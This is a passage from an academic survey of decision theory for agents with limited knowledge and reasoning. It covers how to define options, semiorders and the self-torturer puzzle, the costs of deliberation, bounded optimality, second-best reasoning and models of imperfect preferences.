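The formula also gives a sensible result for the buttons. If the agent can't try to press the winning button because it doesn't know which one that is, the act has a value of zero. If guessing counts as trying, the act is worth £50. Either way, the agent should take the £60.

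But people may be able to try more things than Pollock allows. Holguín and Lederman (2024) argue in *Trying without fail* that a person can try to do something they believe is impossible. For example, someone might try to knock over a brick wall, pushing as hard as they can, to prove that they can't do it. When people seem unable even to try something, it is because they haven't thought of a way to go about it. If so, Pollock's discount for being unable to try will seldom make a difference.

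The proposal's main weakness is that it takes the list of alternatives as given. Suppose the left button has a 70% chance of winning. Trying to press the winning button is then worth £70 if the agent does it by pressing left, but only £30 if by pressing right. To advise the agent, we have to evaluate "left" and "right" separately, which the formula doesn't require.

### Counting only decisions as options

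According to Hedden, an agent's options are all the decisions it can make now and nothing else. He argues that the agent must be able to take each option and must believe that it can, and that agents with the same beliefs and desires must have the same options.

He illustrates them with a hiker who comes to a raging creek. She could ford it, which would be best, but she seriously doubts that she can. She wouldn't be irrational to turn back, so fording the creek shouldn't count as one of her options. A double with the same beliefs and desires who would fail to get across should receive the same advice. Both can decide to ford the creek, and the expected value of that decision includes the chance of failure.

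This also solves the problem of the buttons. A decision to press the winning button can only lead to a guess, so the decision is worth £50. The professor's case gets a single answer too. Hedden draws on Michael Bratman's view that people can't make a decision they believe they won't carry out. A professor who expects to procrastinate can't decide to accept and write, so the best available decision is to decline.

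Pollock objected that a decision can have consequences that seem irrelevant to the act. Deciding to run for Congress might anger your wife, even though she would be enthusiastic once you were running. Hedden thinks counting such consequences is an advantage. Suppose you believe that God punishes people who decide to skip church but not people who oversleep. Staying home may have a high expected value because you would probably do it by oversleeping, but this gives you no reason to decide to stay home. Hedden's reasoning is more convincing if the aim is to give advice, because nobody can choose to run for Congress without facing the bad consequences of deciding to.

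Koon (2020), in *Options Must Be External*, raises the more serious objection that Hedden's conditions leave nobody with any options. For any person at any moment, there could be someone else in exactly the same mental state who is about to be hit by an unseen bus. Even making a decision takes time, so the second person can't finish making one and has no options. If people in the same mental state must have the same options, the first person has none either.

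Hedden allows that a demon watching someone's brain could prevent a decision. In his later work, he holds that if the demon would block the decision that seems best, there is nothing the person rationally ought to do. Koon replies with the example of a man who can invest his savings, spend them on lottery tickets or jump into a woodchipper. An imp will stop him if he starts to choose investing. Koon argues that jumping into the woodchipper would still be irrational, so the demands of rationality must still apply to the man.

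Koon therefore drops the condition that people in the same mental state have the same options. In *Options for Decision Theory*, Mullen (2018) instead lets the agent's perspective determine its options, which are typically decisions it is certain it can make. The agent should then carry out as much of the best option as it can.

Once options can depend on the outside world, they no longer have to be decisions. Koon proposes that an option is a complete combination of the smallest movements the agent can control. But people can't identify their own movements this precisely. Schwarz discusses a marksman who can hold his rifle in thousands of slightly different ways. If someone offered him a prize for one exact configuration of his joints, he might be able to produce it, but like the agent with the buttons, he wouldn't know which way of holding the rifle it was.

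Schwarz's solution is to give each available decision a tag that doesn't describe it. A robot might have a motor command that it represents only as X. It learns from experience that X moves it to the left 80% of the time, or 50% of the time if the floor is slippery, and uses these probabilities to calculate the expected value of X. The robot can tell its options apart by their tags without assuming anything about the world. In everyday problems, a description such as "press the left button" usually works just as well. Like Hedden, Schwarz has to set aside cases in which something prevents the agent from deciding.

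### Coffee with slightly more sugar

Describing the options in terms the agent can apply removes the button problem, but it doesn't help when options differ by less than the agent can perceive.

Economists usually assume that indifference is transitive, meaning that someone who is indifferent between A and B, and between B and C, is also indifferent between A and C. *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* (Luce, 1956) develops a theory without this assumption. *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic* (Suzuki, 2010) quotes Luce's example of a man who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. We prepare 401 cups, starting with one cube in cup 0 and adding a hundredth of a cube more to each cup than to the last, so cup 400 contains five. The man is indifferent between any cup and the next, but he prefers cup 0 to cup 400.

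His preferences form a semiorder, which means that they satisfy three conditions for any options w, x, y and z:

- He never prefers an option to itself.
- If he prefers w to x and y to z, then he prefers w to z or y to x.
- If he prefers w to x and x to y, then he prefers w to z or z to y.

Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes proved that, for a finite set of options, preferences form a semiorder exactly when we can give each option a value u and find a fixed threshold δ, greater than zero, such that

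the agent prefers x to y if and only if u(x) > u(y) + δ.

Suppose the value of each cup falls by 1 for every hundredth of a cube added, and δ is 50. The man then notices only differences of more than half a cube. He is indifferent between cups 0 and 50 and between cups 50 and 100, but prefers cup 0 to cup 100. The threshold also explains the third condition. If w is noticeably better than x and x is noticeably better than y, then the values of w and y differ by more than 100, so no z can be within 50 of both.

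A trader can exploit this man. The trader gives him cup 0 and offers to swap it for cup 1 at no charge, then cup 1 for cup 2, and so on. The man has no reason to refuse any swap. When he reaches cup 400, the trader offers to return cup 0 for 50 cents. The man much prefers cup 0, so he pays, and ends up with the cup he started with and 50 cents less. If he refuses swaps that gain him nothing, the trader can pay him a tenth of a cent for each one. This costs the trader 40 cents, so the man still loses 10 cents.

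He can protect himself by comparing each new cup with cup 0 instead of with the one in his hand. Cup 51 is the first that tastes worse than cup 0, so he should refuse the swap from cup 50. He also learns that cups 50 and 51 differ, which he can't taste by comparing them directly. But he has to remember how cup 0 tasted or keep a sample of it.

### The self-torturer

The philosopher Warren Quinn described a harder case in 1990. A man wears a device that passes an electric current through his body. Its dial runs from 0, which is off, to 1,000. Once a week he may turn it up by one setting and receive $10,000, but he may never turn it down. He can't feel the difference between one setting and the next, so every week he prefers to take the money. At the highest setting, he has $10 million and is in such pain that he would gladly give back all the money to return to 0.

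Unlike the coffee drinker, who was indifferent between neighboring cups, the self-torturer prefers each setting from 1 to 1,000, with its payment, to the one before. But he also prefers setting 0 to setting 1,000. A threshold of the kind Scott and Suppes describe can't explain this cycle, because strict preference in a semiorder is transitive. If an agent prefers w to x and x to z, the second condition implies that the agent prefers either w to z or x to itself, and the first condition rules out preferring x to itself.

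### Whether he should stop, and where

Perhaps the self-torturer is wrong to think that no step makes him feel worse. Two settings either feel exactly the same or they don't. If every setting felt exactly like the next, setting 1,000 would feel exactly like setting 0. At least one step must therefore change how he feels, even if he can't tell which. A change he can't detect is plausible if Williamson is right that people aren't always in a position to know how they feel. Quinn lets him try out different settings at the start of each week, so he could look for hidden differences by comparing neighboring settings with a third.

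Some of these differences must also be large enough to matter, if each increase in pain is equivalent to a definite loss of money and the losses add up. The man would pay more than $10 million to undo all 1,000 steps, so the average step harms him by more than the $10,000 he receives for it, and at least one step isn't worth taking. Suppose the pain at setting n is as bad for him as losing 20n² dollars. The step from 249 to 250 then adds pain equivalent to losing $9,980, and the next step adds the equivalent of $10,020. He should stop at 250, where he is $1.25 million better off than at the start. At 1,000 he would be $10 million worse off than at the start.

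Quinn thought that the man's preferences need not be mistaken, and that he should choose a reasonable stopping point before he begins and then keep to it. This is good practical advice, but it doesn't remove the conflict between planning and acting. If the man plans to stop at setting 250, he will prefer 251 when he gets there, although his values haven't changed and he has learned nothing unexpected. The absent-minded driver had a best plan, but the self-torturer has none, because he prefers each setting to the one before it and also prefers 0 to 1,000.

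Hedden's account of options makes this solution harder to defend. On that account, the man can decide to stop at 250 only if he doesn't believe that he will change his mind when he gets there. Hedden also argues that we can assess the rationality of single decisions but not of a series of them, because a whole series is never one of the agent's options. The coffee drinker's predictable loss would then be no evidence that any of his choices was irrational. But when someone can foresee the whole series and could decide now to stop partway, the loss seems to count against continuing.

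Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman defended the man's preferences in 2012 but denied that rationality requires him to act on them at every step. Avoiding serious pain is a vague goal, and no single turn of the dial makes the difference between achieving it and failing. On their view, the man can rationally prefer each next setting and still be irrational if he never stops. He has to stop somewhere in a range of acceptable settings, but any setting in that range will do.

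This explains why a person can fail without making an obvious mistake at any step, as when someone puts off a large task ten minutes at a time. But we would have to give up the idea that a series of choices is rational whenever each choice in it is, and we should do so only if the pain at each setting has no definite disvalue. If it has one, as in the example with 20n², the man can work out where to stop by maximizing expected value, and when he prefers one more step each week, he is mistaken about how much that step will hurt.

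## Norms for agents with limited powers of reasoning

If the self-torturer can assign a number to the pain at each setting, he can work out where to stop. But the standard theory ignores the time and effort this takes. In 1967 Savage asked what someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π should do according to the theory. The digit follows logically from what the person already knows, so the laws of probability require a credence of 1 in the correct digit. To comply, the person would have to compute it, even if the prize weren't worth the effort. Savage wondered whether the theory could allow for the time and effort of thinking, "or would that entail paradox?"

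Ordinary people face this problem too. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of an offer of £100 for naming the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds. You could win the money by saying "181 and 457", but you probably won't, even though you haven't forgotten or misread anything.

We can handle some other failings by describing the agent's problem correctly, as with the mushroom picker who knows how often she misjudges mushrooms. If this also works for limited powers of reasoning, an agent who has them could be perfectly rational about its own limits.

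### Thinking as one of the options

*How to Decide How to Decide How to* (Lipman 1991) describes an agent that can take either $100 or a prize worth nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. The agent can see the number but doesn't know whether it is prime. Lipman lets the agent consider both answers possible, although one of them is logically impossible. The philosopher Ian Hacking had answered Savage along these lines in 1967.

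Suppose the agent is 60% confident that the number isn't prime. Taking the prize without testing the number is then worth 0.6 × $200 = $120. If the agent tests the number first, it can take the prize when the number isn't prime and the $100 when it is, which is worth 0.6 × $200 + 0.4 × $100 = $160. The agent should therefore run the test if it costs less than $40.

The drawback of this approach is that it allows sure losses. If the number is prime, the agent will still pay 55 cents for a ticket that returns $1 if it is not prime, and that ticket loses in every possible world. A bookmaker who sells the ticket needs only a faster computer than the agent's, not more information about the world. The agent is therefore incoherent by the usual test. We have to accept some of these losses if we want to say that it can be rational to leave a calculation undone.

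### Deciding how to decide

The agent may not know how long the test will take. It could look for a faster one in a book of algorithms, but the search also takes time, and the agent may not know whether it is worthwhile. Choosing how to decide is a decision too, and so is choosing how to make that choice. It seems odd to assume that an agent who finds it too hard to choose the best act will choose the best method for deciding.

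Lipman turns this regress into a mathematical construction. We start with a list of acts and add every calculation that could help the agent choose among them. The agent may be unsure how much effort these calculations take or how useful they are, so we add every calculation that could reduce that uncertainty, and so on. Lipman asks whether this process ever reaches a fixed point, which is a list that already includes every way of reducing the agent's uncertainty about the options on it.

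Levels 1, 2, 3 and so on may not include every procedure. One procedure could do a calculation from level 1, then one from level 2, and continue without end. It uses every level, so it doesn't belong to any of them. Lipman therefore extends the construction beyond the finite levels, and proves that it eventually stops producing new options if there is a limit on how much a single calculation can reveal. Without such a limit, no list could be complete, because any set of possible states would generate a still larger set of calculations.

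Lipman assumes that once the list is complete, the agent takes whichever option seems best to it. The model already includes the agent's doubts about its options and all its ways of settling them, so he asks what else, apart from whim, could explain its choice. The agent doesn't have to think through the levels, because only the theorist needs them, to construct the list.

This closes the regress in the sense that we can consistently describe a limited agent as choosing optimally, given how it sees its options. But it doesn't give the agent a method for choosing. The proof shows that a complete list exists without showing how to construct one, and it takes the agent's first impressions of its options as given. If the agent is convinced that testing the number would take a century, it will never run the test, and this is optimal in Lipman's model even if the test would take only a second.

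Lipman says a full theory would also have to explain where these impressions come from, which is difficult because they can depend on how someone presents the problem. A person choosing from a list of 45,000 strategies will probably notice if the second is always better than the first, but may not notice if the better one is 20,000th on the list.

Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, objects that the problem looks less and less like one a limited agent faces as the levels increase. Lipman can answer that the agent never has to solve the higher levels. Thorstad also asks for a proof that an agent facing such a problem has a rational option. An infinite list may have no best option. For example, if another minute of thought always brings a small net gain, but thinking forever is worth nothing, then stopping at any particular time is worse than stopping a minute later.

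### A standard for acts and a method for finding them

Expected value can be a standard that determines which acts are best, or a method in which the agent lists its options and calculates the value of each. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* treats it as a standard and points out that, by this standard, an agent usually should not use the method.

The textbook describes an agent that can turn left, turn right, or calculate the expected value of each turn and then take the better one. Suppose that, given the agent's credences and values, turning left is worth 10, turning right is worth 8, and calculating first reduces the value of either turn by 0.5. If the agent calculates, it will turn left, so calculating is worth 9.5, which is less than turning left immediately. In general, calculating is worth the value of the better turn minus the reduction, so it can't be the best option unless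 the reduction is zero.

An ideal agent is already certain that turning left is better. A limited agent may have no idea which turn is better until it calculates. If it considers the two possibilities equally likely, its options look like this:

| | Left has the higher expected value | Right has the higher expected value | Value as the agent sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn left | 10 | 8 | 9 |
| Turn right | 8 | 10 | 9 |
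| Calculate, then turn | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |

It now looks best to calculate. Turning left is still best by the standard of expected value, but the agent can't identify which turn has the higher expected value, even though it can take that turn. In the same way, someone can be able to press the winning button without knowing which button it is. Treating expected value as a standard therefore gives a limited agent no guidance on when to stop and think.

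The textbook answers that people can meet the standard with less calculation, for example through habits, plans and following orders. A musician who tried to calculate the expected value of every possible next note would ruin the performance. Someone who values keeping to their plans can maximize expected value just by following them. But the textbook accepts that this is true even if the plan was a mistake when they made it. If wanting to follow a plan is enough to make following it valuable, the standard becomes too easy to meet.

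A method that takes little effort can also miss the best act. The economist Herbert Simon suggested satisficing, which means taking the first option that is good enough. In Thorstad's example, someone looking for a hotel books the first room that costs less than $150, is within five miles of a conference, has at least three stars and includes breakfast. They turn down an excellent $100 room because it is six miles away, and book a barely acceptable one for almost $150. Satisficing may still have been a sensible way to choose, because comparing every hotel would have taken too long.

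Simon called behavior procedurally rational when it results from appropriate deliberation, so on his view booking the worse room was rational. Thorstad objects that this makes us assess acts and ways of thinking together, even when they deserve different verdicts. He uses a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many intelligent people say that the ball costs 10 cents, when it costs 5. He cites evidence that these people often realize they might be wrong, so we can't simply blame them for failing to monitor their thinking. Thorstad prefers to assess acts and ways of thinking separately, which lets us say that the traveler chose a sensible way to look for a hotel but booked the wrong room.

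### The best program for a machine

We can also stop the regress by having someone other than the agent choose how the agent will think. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed in 1991 that we look for the program that performs best on a given machine in a given environment. The machine just runs that program, and its thinking time counts as part of its performance. Tash (1994), in *Formal Rationality and Limited Agents*, calls this limited rationality, though it is now better known as bounded optimality.

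Suppose a machine has ten seconds to solve each problem it receives. An exact calculation earns 10 on easy problems but runs out of time on hard ones and earns nothing. A quick rule earns 7 on every problem. A third program checks how hard the problem is, then uses the exact calculation if it is easy and the quick rule if it is hard. The check reduces its earnings by 0.5 each time. The average earnings depend on how many problems are easy:

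| Program | 10% easy | 50% easy | 95% easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact calculation | 1 | 5 | 9.5 |
| Quick rule | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Check first | 6.8 | 8 | 9.35 |

Each of the three programs does best in one of these environments. Thinking about how to think is worthwhile when easy and hard problems are equally common, but not when nearly all the problems are of one kind. The machine doesn't have to work this out, so it faces no regress.

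The designer does have to find the best program, and Tash points out that for speed chess this may be as hard as finding a perfect chess strategy. Satisficing has a similar problem, because someone has to decide what counts as good enough. If the designer's time is limited too, we can ask whether they used it well, but only by treating them as an agent and judging them from outside. Tash concludes that rationality is a relation between an agent and a designer, and that neither can apply the standard to itself.

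Perhaps an agent could be its own designer. In an example from Hacking, someone is given two pairs of five-digit binary numbers and bets on which pair has the larger product. Before multiplying, the person compares the effort of doing so with the likely loss from guessing. This comparison takes effort too, as does deciding whether to make it, but Hacking thought that the effort shrinks at each higher level until we can ignore it. Tash replies that the rule for deciding whether to multiply seems more complicated than multiplication, and that choosing among such rules is harder still. But he allows that the rule may take less work to use than to specify. Hacking's solution can therefore work for an agent that already has a good rule, though it doesn't explain how the agent got it.

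The best program can still choose an act that isn't the best available. If only 10% of problems are easy, a machine with the best of the three programs earns 7 on an easy problem when it could have earned 10. Bounded optimality evaluates programs from the planning stage, but a person who can't replace their own program still has to decide what to do with it.

### When coming closer to the ideal makes things worse

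An agent with limited powers of reasoning should not always come as close as possible to what an ideal agent would do. Morton (2005), in a review of Paul Weirich's *Realistic Decision Theory*, compares imitating an ideal agent to asking what Jesus would do. Jesus could expose himself to temptations that other people should avoid. Similarly, a professor who procrastinates can do worse by accepting an invitation, as an ideal professor would, than by declining it.

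Economists call this the problem of the second best, after a 1956 theorem by Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster. It can affect reasoning as well as action. Suppose a newspaper reader wants to know whether a company will fail. An ideal reader would read all the available reports and never count the same evidence twice. Five newspapers print the same agency report, which should raise the reader's credence in failure from 50% to 60%. She doesn't realize that they share a source, so she treats each as new evidence and multiplies her odds by 1.5 every time. She is 60% confident after one newspaper and 88% confident after five.

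She can take a bet that wins 1 if the company fails and loses 3 if it doesn't. She declines after reading one newspaper but accepts after reading five, although the bet is really worth 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6. Since she can't avoid counting the report more than once, she does better reading fewer newspapers. Good's theorem that free information does no harm doesn't apply to her, because she doesn't conditionalize correctly on what she reads.

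Daoust (2024), in *What Second-Best Epistemology Could Be*, points out that "approximating an ideal" can mean several things. Suppose your ideal party has 100 guests and 100 pieces of cake, but nobody comes. It would be silly to copy a feature of the ideal by making 100 pieces. If you instead preserved a relationship from the ideal, one piece of cake per guest, you would correctly make none.

Lipsey and Lancaster's theorem shows that preserving ideal relationships can also be a mistake. In Daoust's example, someone's welfare depends on how they combine apples, bananas and cherries. The best mix has equal amounts of bananas and cherries and is worth 1.218. If a new constraint rules out the ideal trade-off between apples and cherries, the best remaining mix is worth 1.108 and contains about 50% more cherries than bananas. The ideal relationship between bananas and cherries is then a poor guide,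 even though the constraint isn't specifically about those two fruits.

Such problems tend to arise when the best amount of one thing depends on the amounts of the others, as with a car and gasoline, which are useful only together. Similarly, reading more is valuable only to someone who can recognize repeated evidence. The philosopher Andy Egan has argued that people who form beliefs imperfectly need not combine all their reliable information into one body of beliefs, even if an ideal agent would.

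### Measuring the distance from ideal credences

Julia Staffel's *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019) defends a more careful version of the advice to approximate the ideal. Staffel identifies what is valuable about satisfying a norm, then looks for a measure of distance from the norm on which getting closer brings more of that value. For credences, the benefits are greater accuracy and better guidance for action.

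Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain and 0.6 that it won't. The next table shows the sure loss and the penalty as both credences move toward 0.5. The sure loss is what a bookmaker can gain by selling this person a $1 ticket on each outcome, and the penalty is the sum of the Brier scores for the two credences.

| Credence in rain | Credence in no rain | Sure loss | Penalty if it rains | Penalty if it stays dry |
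|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 20¢ | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 10¢ | 0.505 | 0.505 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.02 | 1.62 |

Moving both credences toward 0.5 reduces the sure loss and improves accuracy whatever the weather. The credences in the last row also obey the laws of probability, but they are much less accurate if it stays dry. The benefits therefore depend on the direction of the change as well as the gain in coherence.

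*Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value* (2022) argues that the size of a person's sure loss is a poor measure of how well their credences guide action, because most decisions don't involve a bookmaker who can exploit every inconsistency. The paper repairs Staffel's strategy by measuring both accuracy and practical value with strictly proper scoring rules. Under these rules, any coherent set of credences has a better expected score than every alternative, when the expectation is calculated from those credences. If the two measures are similar enough, there is always a way to move incoherent credences toward coherence that improves both.

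This helps less with Savage's problem. *Settling the Unsettled*, a discussion of Staffel's book, observes that most people understandably have a credence of 0.5 in an unproven mathematical theorem. The ideal credence is 1 in a theorem and 0 in a false mathematical claim, so someone who doesn't know which they are considering can't tell whether to raise or lower their credence. In the rain example, the person only has to notice that the two credences add up to more than 1. Staffel's account can explain why a credence of 0.9 in a theorem would be better than 0.5, but a person may need a proof to have a good reason for raising their credence to 0.9. Daoust adds that Staffel accepts that second-best problems can arise when ideals have several sources and don't always agree.

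### Correcting the mistakes one can

Weirich's 2004 book proposes rules for people in nonideal conditions. According to Morton's account of these rules, people who can easily correct their mistakes should correct the relevant ones and then maximize expected value, while people with limited cognitive powers should make a reasonable effort to correct their mistakes before maximizing. Weirich evaluates a choice separately from the process that led to it. If investors have plenty of evidence that the market will crash but sell their shares because of a horoscope, they make the right choice for a bad reason.

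Morton doubts that people can rely on these rules. Even after a reasonable effort, trying to maximize may work out worse than using a rule of thumb. Weirich answers that the calculation should include the costs of deciding. Morton suggests that a person might then calculate early in life that they should never try to maximize again. A person may also be unable to tell which of their mistakes they can correct, or at what cost. Morton thinks ordinary people are a lot like this, but suspects that Weirich would call such a person incurably irrational.

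The newspaper reader creates a further difficulty because she can correct her failure to read enough but not her habit of counting evidence twice. Reading more therefore makes her worse off. Weirich could say that reading more isn't a relevant correction in her case. But she would have to know about the habit to see this, and if she knew, she could probably do something about it.

Morton questions whether we need rules at all. Philosophers have useful principles for weighing evidence, but few think these add up to rules for what to believe. Decisions may be similar. We could then have good ways of judging how well people with limited powers of reasoning decide, without having instructions they can follow.

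### Which part of the agent is at fault

Even judging people this way requires knowing what they believe and want. In *The Parts of an Imperfect Agent*, Aronowitz argues that we may not be able to determine this from their behavior. Suppose a restaurant serves Xi'an noodles and eggplant, and you slightly prefer the eggplant. You then notice Lanzhou noodles on the menu, which you like less than Xi'an noodles, and you now prefer the Xi'an noodles to the eggplant. Experiments have found many shifts of this kind. They seem irrational, because an option you aren't going to choose shouldn't change how you rank the other two.

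Andrew Howes and colleagues proposed in 2016 that people have stable preferences but can't observe them accurately. Suppose you are choosing a dish. You know that the eggplant is worth 6 to you, but the Xi'an noodles are equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 10. Their expected value is 5, so you choose the eggplant. You then realize that you would enjoy the Xi'an noodles more than the Lanzhou noodles, whose value was uncertain over the same range. The better of two such dishes has an expected value of about 6.67, so you should switch to the Xi'an noodles. Aronowitz calls this a structural model because it puts a barrier inside the agent between its preferences and the part that makes decisions.

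Her alternative, the dispositional model, adapts an idea of Thomas Icard's. In a Galton box, balls fall through rows of pegs and pile up in a bell curve, although nothing in the box represents that curve. Similarly, you may have no hidden ranking of dishes. Your preference may just be your tendency to favor one dish or another in a given situation.

Aronowitz constructs the two models so that they use the same mathematics and predict the same choices. In the structural model, your preferences are consistent, but your choices don't always match them. In the dispositional model, your choices always match your preferences, but your preferences don't form a consistent ranking. You are therefore rational in a different way in each model, and observing your choices could not show which model is right.

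Ideal decision theory can't settle the question either, because it deals with what an agent does in each situation, not how the agent works inside. Studying the brain would help only if we already knew what in it would count as a preference. The structural model is the simpler explanation for someone whose choices are very consistent, and the dispositional model for someone whose choices are very erratic, but most people seem to fall in between.

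This makes it harder to treat an agent's faults as part of the problem it faces. Switching to the noodles can be a rational response to poor information about yourself if your preferences are hidden from you, but if they are only tendencies, there was no hidden ranking for you to be uninformed about. Aronowitz thinks that we need additional norms for imperfect agents, on matters such as efficiency, partial coherence and how an agent learns, and that neither ideal theory nor psychology can supply them alone.
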